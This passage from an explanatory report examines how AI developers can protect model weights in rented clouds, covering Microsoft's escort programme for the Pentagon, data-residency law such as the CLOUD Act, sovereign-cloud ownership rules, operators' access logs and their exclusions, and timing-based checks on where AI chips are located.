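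Crowley made a better argument by comparing the cloud with other software the government bought. He recalled asking a federal official whether only US citizens had written the code in products from suppliers such as IBM, and the official could not be sure. If the government already ran software by unknown foreign programmers, Crowley reasoned, it should not treat the cloud differently. He was right that staffing limits on a cloud's operators do not cover the people who write its software, and today's sovereign clouds have the same gap. But a supplier usually tests a finished product before release and sells it to many customers, any of whom might discover a fault. An engineer who dictates commands to an escort on one live system can aim at a single target, and only the escort sees the commands before they run.

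ProPublica did not report any attack by an escorted engineer, but it noted that one would be difficult to detect. The case therefore proves that the staffing limit failed to keep out the people it was meant to exclude, but not that they did any harm. The Pentagon might still worry because, according to Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, it would be hard for any Chinese citizen or company to resist a direct request from the security forces.

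### What Microsoft told the government

Several people warned Microsoft about the arrangement. A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed it before it began. Around 2016, a project manager at Lockheed Martin, the defence company that recruited the first escorts, doubted that such low pay would attract people able to do the job. One escort raised the knowledge gap with Microsoft repeatedly, most recently in April 2025.

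Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, also warned the government in 2024. He complained to a Defense Department hotline and wrote to members of Congress. The inspector general's office at DISA interviewed him and, separately, three others connected with the company. In August it closed the case and referred the information to DISA's management. When ProPublica asked about the escorts a year later, DISA's spokesman at first could not find anyone at the agency who had heard of them.

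Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the practice and that the government approved it. The company's security plan of 28 February 2025, which ProPublica obtained, makes that claim hard to accept in full. The 125-page plan describes "Escorted Access" in several paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through, explaining that a screened operator accompanies "non-screened personnel". It does not disclose that these personnel include foreigners working abroad or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company, and it never mentions China.

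DISA reviewed the plan and accepted it. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, blamed a failure to ask Microsoft "the perfect question". An attentive official could have asked who the unscreened people were and where they sat, but only Microsoft knew the answer, and the department had already told the company that it cared about citizenship. A developer negotiating a staffing term could therefore require the operator to list the countries from which anyone, including people who never log in themselves, gives instructions to the cluster.

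ProPublica reported later in July that Microsoft used a similar system beyond the Pentagon, in its Government Community Cloud, whose customers included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. AWS and Oracle both denied using staff in China to support federal customers, but their denials do not cover staff in other foreign countries. Google issued a broader denial and said it has no digital escort programme and that the people who support its sensitive government systems meet the official requirements on location, citizenship and clearance.

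### From hands on the keyboard to indirect access

Much of the dispute was about the word "access". In DISA's account, the escorted experts had no hands-on access and only advised authorised administrators, who performed the tasks. On that reading Microsoft complied with the rule, because an American always typed the command, but security depends more on who chooses the command. ProPublica reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, conceded that Microsoft had designed the programme to comply with contracting rules but said that it had exposed the department to "unacceptable risk".

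Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Pentagon's cloud within days of the first report. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth sent the company a letter of concern, a milder step than the formal notice that can lead to contract termination. He also opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security and ordered a new outside audit. He had written in July that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain the department's systems, but a month later his office told ProPublica that using escorted foreigners for infrastructure support might be an acceptable risk, depending on their country of origin, if they could view systems but not operate them.

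The rule that followed in September adopted this more permissive approach. It allows only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's cloud, ProPublica reported. Their escorts must be technically qualified in the system concerned. Operators must also log the identities of the escort and the escorted person, the escorted person's country of origin, the commands executed and the settings changed. Under these requirements, Microsoft could not have used its engineers in China, and the escorts for its engineers elsewhere would have had to understand the scripts they pasted.

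Congress went further in the annual defence law, which President Trump signed in December 2025. According to ProPublica, the law requires the defence secretary to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud. Because the ban covers indirect access, providers can no longer argue that it excludes engineers who dictate commands for someone else to enter.

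Accounts of the law differ on whether it restricts citizenship or location. ProPublica describes a ban on anyone based in the listed countries. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a trade summary of the bill, describes a ban on their citizens, even under the supervision of an American. The Pentagon's inspector general began an audit in March 2026 in response to the law, and the title of its announcement, Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026), continues with "Located in Countries of Concern". (The Trump administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

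If the law restricts citizenship, the engineer with the green card can no longer work on the Pentagon's cloud from Virginia, although the older rule allowed it. If it restricts location, she can keep working there, but an American colleague could not log in during a trip to Shanghai. A cautious operator would exclude both. An operator that applies the ban to Pentagon work has a defence against a claim of citizenship discrimination, because a statute requires the ban. It would not have that defence if it copied the ban into a private contract.

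DISA's June 2026 edition appears to end the remaining use of escorts for people with electronic access. According to InfusionPoints, the edition classes every employee of the operator with access to the systems as an administrator, who needs a Tier 3 federal background investigation at level 4 as well as at the higher levels. Escorting is now for people without electronic access, such as cleaners and delivery drivers. InfusionPoints sells help with these assessments and has an interest in making the rules sound demanding, but it quotes the sentence on administrators directly, and that wording makes it hard to justify using an unvetted adviser.

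It is harder to establish whether operators have complied. In December 2025 the Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's question about how Hegseth's investigation and the outside audit were progressing. The law requires the defence secretary to brief congressional committees by June 2026, and then annually for three years, on matters including security incidents and how well the controls work.

### Data Guardian and the skill of the person watching

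Microsoft sells European customers a related service, Data Guardian, which it announced in June 2025, the month before the escort story broke. When a Microsoft engineer remotely accesses a system that stores or processes customers' data in Europe, Microsoft staff who live in Europe approve the access and monitor it in real time. The service logs the access in a tamper-evident ledger, which reveals later alterations. Engineers outside Europe can still do the work, under what Microsoft calls "additional human and technical oversight".

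This is better than the escort system in several respects. Microsoft tells customers about the supervision openly, whereas it described the escorts deep in a confidential plan. Customers can also review the access log. Microsoft says the supervisors are its own personnel, who are more likely to know its systems than contractors whom a staffing company chose for their clearances.

In other respects Data Guardian is weaker. The American escorts entered the commands themselves, so nothing could happen until they acted. Under Data Guardian, the distant engineer seems to operate the system while a European watches and has to interrupt if something goes wrong. The watchers must live in Europe, but there is no citizenship or clearance requirement. The announcement neither excludes engineers in any particular country nor promises that the watcher will be qualified in the system under repair. The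 Pentagon added both conditions to its own rules three months later.

The escorts' main weakness could therefore recur. Suppose an engineer abroad connects to a training cluster to diagnose slow storage, and a Microsoft employee in Dublin approves the session and watches. The engineer runs a command that copies files to another server for analysis. This is a normal way to diagnose a storage fault, but if the files are pieces of a checkpoint, a thief would take the weights the same way. The employee would have to recognise the file names, know where the copies were going and stop the session quickly. Otherwise the weights could be gone in under half an hour, and the ledger would record the theft without preventing it.

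A developer that controls its own operating system can rely less on the watcher by refusing all remote logins to the servers, or by having one of its own engineers, who knows what a checkpoint looks like, approve each command. That engineer still could not see the management network, where the operator's staff can install firmware without logging in to the developer's system. AWS's Nitro design avoids the problem of an unqualified watcher by limiting maintenance to a fixed set of commands, so nobody has to judge an unfamiliar script during a live session.

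## Does keeping data in one country keep it from another country's authorities?

A court can order a cloud operator to retrieve a customer's data and hand it over, even if the contract limits which of the operator's staff can normally log in. Customers often buy a promise of data residency to prevent this, but the promise only fixes where the data is stored. The court's power depends more on which companies it can punish for disobeying than on the data's location.

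### What the promise covers

A residency promise usually covers customer content, the files that a customer uploads or creates. In a training run, these are the data, code and checkpoints. AWS has added controls to its European cloud that also keep customer-created metadata, such as storage names and access rules, in the EU. Operators often treat other kinds of data separately, so that data may leave the territory unless the contract covers it too.

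| Data | Example from a training run | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | Administrators' names, invoices | Who runs the project and how much computing it buys |
| Telemetry | Power use, chip temperatures, error counts | When the run began, how large it is and when it crashed |
| Support files | A crash dump sent in with a fault report | Pieces of the weights |
| Backups | A second copy of a checkpoint at another site | The whole model |

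Support files are easy to overlook. When a server crashes, it may save a crash dump, which is a copy of its memory at that moment. If an engineer attaches the dump to a fault report, part of the model goes wherever the support team keeps its files. Microsoft's European residency programme covered customer data from January 2023, added personal data in system logs a year later, and added support data only in February 2025.

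A residency promise may also cover a larger territory than the customer expects. If the operator promises to keep data in the EU, it may keep a backup in any of 27 countries, each with its own police and courts.

### The emails in Dublin

The current American law grew out of a dispute that began in 2013, when a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft kept the emails in Dublin. It gave prosecutors the account records, which it stored in the United States, but refused to fetch the emails because it believed a US warrant had no force in Ireland.

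An appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016, but judges in other parts of the country did not have to follow that ruling. In *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google* (2017), Google raised the same objection about data on its foreign servers. The account holders lived in the United States, and Google could move their data between countries at its own convenience. The court ordered Google to comply. If the data's location had decided the case, Google could have put an American suspect's emails beyond the reach of an American warrant by moving them abroad.

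The Supreme Court heard Microsoft's case in February 2018, but Congress settled the question a month later by passing the CLOUD Act. *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021), the provision the Act added to the U.S. Code, requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

### What counts as control

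*Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out that the Act never defines that phrase. American judges have interpreted it in civil lawsuits using two tests. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, others whether it could do so in practice. A parent company that owns all of a subsidiary can usually replace its managers, so under either test it would struggle to claim that the subsidiary's files are outside its control. An operator that cannot technically read a customer's data has a better argument.

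Skadden, in *Understanding the CLOUD* (2018), and AWS both read the CLOUD Act as covering every email and cloud storage provider with operations in the United States, whether or not the provider is American. A French operator that opened a data centre in Virginia could therefore be ordered to hand over files stored in France, but only if the court found that the company named in the order controlled them.

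Other governments claim similar powers. China requires its citizens and companies to assist its intelligence services inside and outside the country, according to *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate's law committee. The EU's 2023 e-evidence regulation lets prosecutors demand data from providers that offer services in the EU, wherever the data is stored.

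### How a provider can resist

Investigators need a warrant from a US judge to obtain a customer's files under the CLOUD Act. The judge must have good reason to expect that the files contain evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction. Prosecutors who suspected an AI developer of fraud might get a warrant, but wanting to know how a foreign model worked should not be sufficient grounds for one.

According to Richard, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American authorities collect foreigners' data from US-based cloud providers without a warrant, even when the servers are abroad. The government may not use section 702 to target US persons, which here include American companies. President Biden's 2022 order on intelligence gathering banned collecting foreign trade secrets to give US companies a competitive advantage, but allowed collecting them to protect national security.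 A government that regards frontier models as a security matter could easily invoke that exception.

The CLOUD Act gives providers a special motion to cancel or narrow an order that would make them break a foreign law. They can use it only if the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and the foreign country has an agreement with the United States under the Act. The US Department of Justice says these agreements are for "trusted foreign partners". Britain and Australia have them, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019.

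A provider that cannot use the motion can still appeal to comity, the older principle that a court should consider another country's interests before ordering someone to break its laws. It might cite Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, under which a foreign court order alone does not justify a transfer. But that article covers personal data, so it would protect a developer's user records better than its model weights. The judge may also decide that the American interest matters more.

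Encryption protects data more dependably, because the Act creates no new power to make a provider decrypt it. AWS says it can answer a legal request only where it is technically able to. If a developer encrypts its checkpoints in its own software and keeps the keys, the operator can hand over only unreadable files. The authorities then have to approach the developer, which learns of the investigation and can contest it in court. External key management protects less, because the operator still handles the data key.

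American courts have not settled whether the authorities could force a cloud operator to build a way into its own systems. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. It dropped the case after finding another method, before any appeals court had ruled. A similar order to an AI developer's cloud operator might demand altered firmware on a training server, where the weights are readable.

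### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France executives. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) names them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the questions concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public bodies.

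The senators asked Carniaux to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without French approval. According to the Senate's report, he answered, "No, I can't guarantee that", in a translation from the news site Brussels Signal quoted in Pixel Envy's *French Data Under U.S. Firms Is Not Protected From U.S. Government Access*. ActuIA reported that Microsoft would hand over data if a valid order compelled it, but that it contests requests it considers abusive. The company added that no such request had affected a European company or public body.

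Carniaux admitted less than some headlines suggested, because no lawyer, at AWS or elsewhere, can honestly promise that their company will defy every future court order. How often companies have handed over such data is more useful evidence. AWS says it has given the US government no enterprise or government content stored outside the United States since it began reporting the figure in 2020.

These records suggest that American prosecutors rarely, if ever, use the Act against large foreign customers. Prosecutors often have an easier route, since Justice Department guidance from 2017 advises them to ask a company for its own data before going to its cloud provider. But outsiders cannot check the figures against secret orders, and AWS's count leaves out account records and individual customers. The records also concern ministries and insurers, so they are a weak guide to what would happen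 to a frontier model, which a government might want far more than an insurer's files.

### German companies with an American owner

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud relies on a German parent company and its three German subsidiaries. One subsidiary employs the operating staff, another owns the infrastructure, and the third holds the certificates that prove a service is genuine.

This gives Amazon a real obstacle to cite if a US court orders it to produce a file. The staff who would have to retrieve the file live in the EU, are bound by EU law and are trained to handle conflicting demands. AWS says technical controls prevent its staff elsewhere from reaching customers' content. If the German staff refused, the court could fine Amazon but would have little power over the staff themselves.

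Amazon still owns the whole chain of German companies. The owner of a German limited company can normally instruct its managing directors, although they may refuse instructions that would break the law. One of the two directors, Stefan Hoechbauer, also runs AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. Three of the five advisory board members are Amazon executives, according to AWS's published biographies. European customers sign contracts with an Amazon company in Luxembourg, which is outside the German chain.

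A University of Cologne opinion for Germany's interior ministry concluded that American disclosure duties extend to data in EU data centres, according to *Cloud*, an article on the German site digital-magazin.de. Amazon's wholly owned German companies could delay an American order and bring German law into the dispute, but Amazon would still find it hard to persuade an American judge that it does not control them.

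### Local owners, American software

France tries to solve this problem by limiting ownership. In 2022 its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, added protection against foreign laws to its SecNumCloud qualification, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud, premier bilan 10 ans après la sortie du référentiel*. A shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24 per cent of a qualified operator's capital or votes, and all such shareholders together at most 39 per cent.

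S3NS, Thales' operator that uses Google technology, qualified in December 2025. Bleu, the Orange and Capgemini venture that uses Microsoft technology, opened its full service in October 2026, according to Clapaud (2026), *Le cloud Bleu est là*. ChannelNews' *Bleu obtient les certifications ISO 27001 et HDS* reported that Bleu was still seeking the qualification a month earlier. SAP's Delos Cloud, in Germany, does not operate under the French rules.

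A US order to Google or Microsoft would reach a company that neither owns the operator nor holds the data of the operator's customers, which is an advantage over AWS's structure. Google or Microsoft could truthfully answer that it has nothing to produce.

The American provider still writes the software. The US government could try to make it hide a spying function in an update, which is one reason S3NS quarantines and examines updates before installing them. The government could also forbid updates, and the cloud would gradually become outdated and less secure. Ownership caps don't protect the local partners from American pressure either, because the caps depend on where a shareholder is based, not where it does business. Thales, Capgemini, Orange and SAP all have business in the United States, so an American court might at least try to put pressure on them.

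Qualified services cost 25 to 40 per cent more than the same provider's unqualified ones, according to figures from France's national audit office that Richard cites. Operators need two to three years to qualify. Only 11 had done so by July 2026, although LeMagIT quotes an ANSSI official as saying that three times as many were in the queue.

### The trustee that Microsoft abandoned

Microsoft tried a different arrangement in Germany in 2016. It supplied the cloud technology, while T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, acted as data trustee and controlled access to the data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. Microsoft's engineers could access customers' data only with permission from T-Systems or the customer, and T-Systems supervised that access.

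The trustee was meant to ensure that Microsoft neither possessed nor controlled the data. This arrangement had a serious legal basis. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, a Columbia Law Review article, treats changing how a cloud is managed as one way to shelter data from the exclusive reach of US law. But no court ever tested the German version, and the trustee had American ties. Deutsche Telekom controls T-Mobile US, one of America's largest mobile networks, so a US court could have threatened a large business there.

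The arrangement closed for commercial reasons before anyone settled the legal question. The German cloud cost more than Microsoft's ordinary one, and new features arrived late or not at all. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018, saying that customers wanted the full range of services and a connection to its global cloud. It shut the service down in October 2021. A frontier developer would probably tolerate such delays even less, because it needs the newest chips soon after they come out.

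### European certification in late 2026

The EU has tried for years to agree on a common cloud certificate, the EUCS. An early draft would have required foreign providers to form joint ventures with European companies, but lawmakers later dropped this requirement, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme*. France wanted the certificate's highest level to include protection from foreign law, but a group of countries led by Germany opposed this, and the negotiations collapsed in 2024.

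The European Commission has since split the question in two. Its January 2026 proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act would base certificates on technical criteria alone and exclude sovereignty requirements as far as possible, according to Clifford Chance (2026). A second proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026, covers ownership and foreign law. Public bodies would have to assess their risks and choose a cloud at one of four levels:

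| Level | Main requirement | Commission's estimate of public-sector demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | 70% |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU as well, with measures to prevent foreign access and foreign shutdowns | 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, and staff with EU citizenship | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | 1% |

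The Commission expects most public services to need only residency, which American operators can already provide. Level 2 would be harder for them. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* explains that a foreign-controlled provider would have to prevent other countries' authorities from reaching customer data. Given Carniaux's testimony, Microsoft probably could not promise that without encryption it cannot undo. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the CLOUD Act makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach", according to Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. Even so, the Commission could recognise some foreign providers at level 3.

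Two members of the European Parliament presented a draft report on the proposal in November 2026. They warned of "label shopping" and want accredited auditors to apply the levels consistently across the EU, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They would also extend the assessments to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy and transport, as techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains. Training a commercial AI model would probably fall outside both the proposal and the draft report. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* notes that the Commission had not said whether training capacity would have its own requirements.

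The EU aims to adopt the law in late 2027. Until then, a customer cannot buy a cloud with an EU-wide certificate of protection from foreign law, and sellers can use the word "sovereign" fairly freely. In July 2026 Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral advertised a joint "sovereign" offer that did not meet the French definition, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*.

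### Israel's coded payments

A customer may never learn of a disclosure if the court also orders the operator to keep quiet. Israel apparently tried to solve this problem in Project Nimbus, its $1.2 billion 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the contract included a secret signal to alert Israel to such disclosures, as Arab News' *Google, Amazon agree to Israel’s ‘wink’ demand to signal foreign data access* (2025) recounts.

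Dawn reported, citing leaked finance ministry documents, that a company that secretly gave Israeli data to a foreign authority had to pay Israel within 24 hours. The amount was based on the foreign country's telephone code, so a disclosure to Italy (code 39) meant paying 3,900 shekels and one to the United States (code 1) meant paying 1,000. Canada also uses code 1, so a payment of 1,000 shekels would not show which of the two countries had received the data. If a gag order prohibited even this signal, the company had to pay 100,000 shekels, which would reveal the disclosure but not the recipient. Microsoft lost its bid for the contract partly because it refused some of Israel's terms, according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*.

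Google and Amazon both denied evading their legal obligations. The reporting gives good reason to think the clause existed, but doesn't establish that either company ever made such a payment. An AI developer would be unwise to copy the clause, because an American judge could treat a coded payment as a violation of the gag order, and the signal would arrive only after the provider had handed over the weights. A developer that keeps its own keys gets lawful warning for stored checkpoints, because the authorities have to go to the developer to get a readable copy.

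### Training abroad, or on American machines

Suppose an American developer trains a model in Norway on a Norwegian operator's servers. US authorities can order the developer to produce its files, so they don't need the operator's help. Storing the weights in Norway therefore doesn't protect them from US authorities, and it also exposes them to Norwegian courts and police, who could seize the servers. If the operator were American, both governments could put pressure on the same company. That operator also couldn't use the CLOUD Act's special motion, because its customer would be a US person.

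This developer has little reason to want a strict residency clause. If relations between the two countries broke down, a duty to keep checkpoints in Norway would prevent the developer from bringing the model home. It would benefit more from a right to remove and destroy its data at short notice, and from a promise to notify it like the one CoreWeave gave OpenAI, extended to cover orders from Norwegian authorities.

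A French developer using American-owned servers near Paris faces more risk from the United States. American authorities could approach the operator without telling the developer, and section 702 does not protect foreign companies as it does American ones. The developer could encrypt its checkpoints, but that would protect only the stored copies. The US government could also order the operator to stop serving the developer, wherever the data is stored.

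Moving to a SecNumCloud operator would remove American ownership but cost more. If the French premium applied to a 90-day run costing $216 million, it would add $54 million to $86 million. The developer would also have to find a qualified operator with enough chips for the run. It could buy its own machines instead, but the leading AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company under US export controls.

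## How can a customer check that the terms are being kept?

A developer sees little of what happens inside any operator's building and may have no right to send in its own auditors. Outside certificates help somewhat, and AWS has obtained SOC 2 and C5 (a German government standard for cloud security) reports and seven ISO certifications for its European cloud. But auditors only sample an operator's conduct at intervals. Between audits, the developer depends on what its own machines can detect and what the operator reports.

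| Term | What the customer can observe | What it has to take from the operator | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | Every request to its own key device | That the operator's systems erase the data key after use | Someone copying the data key from a machine's memory |
| Staff | Logins to its own servers; entries in the operator's access log | Who is behind each account | A person dictating commands to an authorised colleague |
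| Location | How fast a chip answers, which limits how far away it can be | Where backups and support files go | A second copy in another country |
| Exclusive hardware | Serial numbers and reported firmware versions | Who else uses the management network and the storage | A tap on a cable; altered firmware that reports the right version |

### Counting requests for a key

A developer that keeps the wrapping key on its own device has a record of every request to unwrap a data key, and it can predict how many there should be. If a run uses 6,250 servers and each attaches one encrypted volume at the start, the device should record 6,250 requests, then almost none until a server fails or the run restarts. A request that doesn't follow a failure or restart is a reason to call the operator.

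The developer can also test the key by refusing a request on purpose and checking that the volume fails to attach. If the volume doesn't attach, this route to the data depends on the key, though there may be other routes.

The device's record ends when it releases a data key, so it would not show whether an insider later copied that key from the host's memory. Remote attestation reduces this risk because the device can refuse to release the key to any machine that reports unapproved software, but it covers only the moment of release. If the wrapping key is in the operator's own key service, the operator also produces the log of requests.

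### What an access log leaves out

To check staffing terms, a customer relies mostly on the operator's logs. Google's version, Access Transparency, is a useful example because Google publishes a list of what it doesn't record. The service creates an entry when Google staff access content that a customer has uploaded. eWeek's *New 'Transparency' Logs Tell Customers When Google Accesses Cloud Data* reports that entries arrive in near real time. Customers can feed them into their own security monitoring, as Google Cloud's *Access Transparency overview* suggests. The service is off by default, so customers have to ask for it, according to Cloudaware, which sells cloud-management software.

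A log entry includes the country of the employee's office, which helps somewhat in checking a residence rule, but not the employee's citizenship. It also identifies an account, and the customer has to trust that the right person was using it. In the Pentagon's case, such a log would have shown only the cleared American escorts.

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the cases in which Google makes no log entry. One is when the law forbids Google to notify the customer, so the log would not show the secret orders that Israel's coded payments were apparently meant to reveal. Google also does not log when its staff see the names of projects, servers and storage buckets, so a developer that named a bucket after an unreleased model would have no record of who had read the name. If the customer itself has given a Google employee permission to see the content, Google records the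 access in a different log, which the customer has to switch on.

The widest exclusion from the log covers Google's standard automated systems. Google checks that each job they run comes from code that several people have reviewed for security and privacy. The exclusion is sensible, because a cloud constantly moves its customers' files and logging every movement would make the few important entries hard to find. But an insider who got a harmful change past the reviewers could copy a checkpoint without creating an entry. Some AI products have a further gap, such as Google's platform for building AI agents, where staff access to customers' data "isn't always logged", according to Google Cloud's *Supported services*.

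Some operators make later changes to the log detectable. In a typical tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from that entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An operator that controls the whole log could recalculate those hashes, so the customer has to keep a copy of a recent hash where the operator can't reach it. A customer that saved the hash of entry 900 last night can detect any later change to the first 900 entries.

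A customer cannot use the hashes to detect an access that nobody logged, because a chain with a missing event is just as consistent as a complete one. Microsoft claims that Data Guardian's ledger records every remote access by its engineers, but only someone with access to the system could establish whether all the ways into it pass through the ledger. Microsoft has promised to engage an independent auditor to verify its European commitments. Even a complete ledger of remote access would omit a technician's physical access to the server.

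A developer can run some tests of its own. It can file a support ticket that requires the operator's staff to open a particular file, then check whether the operator's log records the access. This tests only the ordinary route. To detect access by other routes, the developer can leave decoys in its storage, such as a file of realistic passwords that work only on a system it watches. If anyone tries one, somebody has read the storage, whatever the operator's log shows. Decoys can still miss a careful thief, who would take the weights without trying the passwords.

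### Proving where a chip is

Timing a chip's replies can prove that it is near a given place, because no signal travels faster than light. In glass fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a request and receives the reply after *t* milliseconds. The signal has travelled at most 200*t* kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 100*t* kilometres away. A reply after 2 milliseconds places the chip within 200 kilometres of the landmark.

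A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is, because network detours and busy equipment add delay. A chip in the next street might take 5 milliseconds to answer. Fast replies also need some caution, because radio signals and light in newer hollow-core fibre travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. A careful verifier would therefore treat a 2-millisecond reply as proof that the chip is within 300 kilometres, not 200.

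The timing must be precise enough to rule out neighbouring countries. A 2-millisecond reply to a landmark in Frankfurt doesn't prove that a chip is in Germany, because Strasbourg and Luxembourg City are both less than 200 kilometres from Frankfurt. A reply within half a millisecond would prove it. Using several landmarks can also narrow the area, since the chip must be where all the circles around them overlap.

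Many methods estimate the distance instead of calculating its upper limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one that uses past measurements from each landmark to find the chip's most likely location. An estimate is more precise than a limit but easier to manipulate. Suppose ordinary traffic in a region travels at half the speed of light in fibre, so the verifier takes a 4-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is 200 kilometres away. A smuggler with a direct private line could have the chip 400 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could exploit unused fibre and fast connections in this way to disguise a chip's location.

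The verifier also has to know that the chip itself answered, because otherwise a cheap computer near the landmark could reply for a chip on another continent. The landmark therefore sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that the maker built into it. A relay near the landmark could still pass the number to the distant chip, but the delay in getting the signature back would reveal the distance. Signing takes time too, and every millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit on how far away the chip could be. The verifier can subtract the signing time only if it knows how fast the chip can sign.

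A thief who extracts the chip's key can put it in the relay, which can then answer immediately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for more secure AI chips, argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy. The *TEE.fail* attack extracted comparable keys from server processors, which suggests that key theft is a real weakness. An attacker could also take over a landmark and report false times, so a developer would be safer running its own landmarks.

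The customer can't do the rest alone, because Avellar and Grunewald expect that chip makers will have to update their firmware so that chips can respond to such queries securely and automatically. They estimate that development would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is cheap for a company like Nvidia.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggested that location checks could help cloud customers confirm that an operator processes their data in accordance with local law. These checks could work for processing because a chip can be in only one place at a time. Customers cannot verify a residency promise for stored data, because a file can be copied to several places. Timing how fast the storage returns random pieces of a checkpoint could show that one copy is nearby, but no measurement can rule out a backup elsewhere.

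### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Governments want location checks mainly to catch smuggled chips, and their interest has advanced the technology. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring large numbers of its chips. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based services can. Avellar and Grunewald note that a rudimentary version of the method had already worked on the H100.

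The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, is generally available and free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. It covers more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require neoclouds (operators that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the location and identity of their chips. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise those who ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

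An AI developer that rents from one of these operators gains a little from the requirement but also gives something up. Fleet Intelligence runs as a program on each server, so on bare metal the operator would presumably need the developer's permission to install it. The program only reads data, and Nvidia publishes its source code. But it continuously sends Nvidia data on power use, temperature and activity, which a strict residency term might forbid if it covered telemetry. The location results are for audits by the US Commerce Department.

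Congress may require some form of verification. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed it that month as untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster acknowledged that the company never put anything in writing.

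The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Several lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that one supporter of tighter controls saw up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

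The Act is weaker than its reputation as a chip-tracking law suggests. The committee's version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and periodic on-site audits would count as one. Rehman objects that an operator that knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. An on-site visit may also fail to detect smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro filled a site with non-working replicas carrying the labels and serial numbers of servers they had already smuggled to China.

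The Act would apply to chips sent abroad, so it would not help a developer training in Texas. Its purpose is to let the government know where chips are, and the customer renting them would learn only what the operator or Nvidia chose to share.

### What an inventory can find

Exclusive hardware is the easiest of the four terms to check, at least in part. A developer that controls the operating system on a bare-metal cluster can record the serial number of every chip, drive and network card on the first day and check every night whether any have changed. With Fleet Intelligence, each GPU also signs a measurement of its own firmware, which Nvidia compares daily, or on request, with the version it issued. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation.

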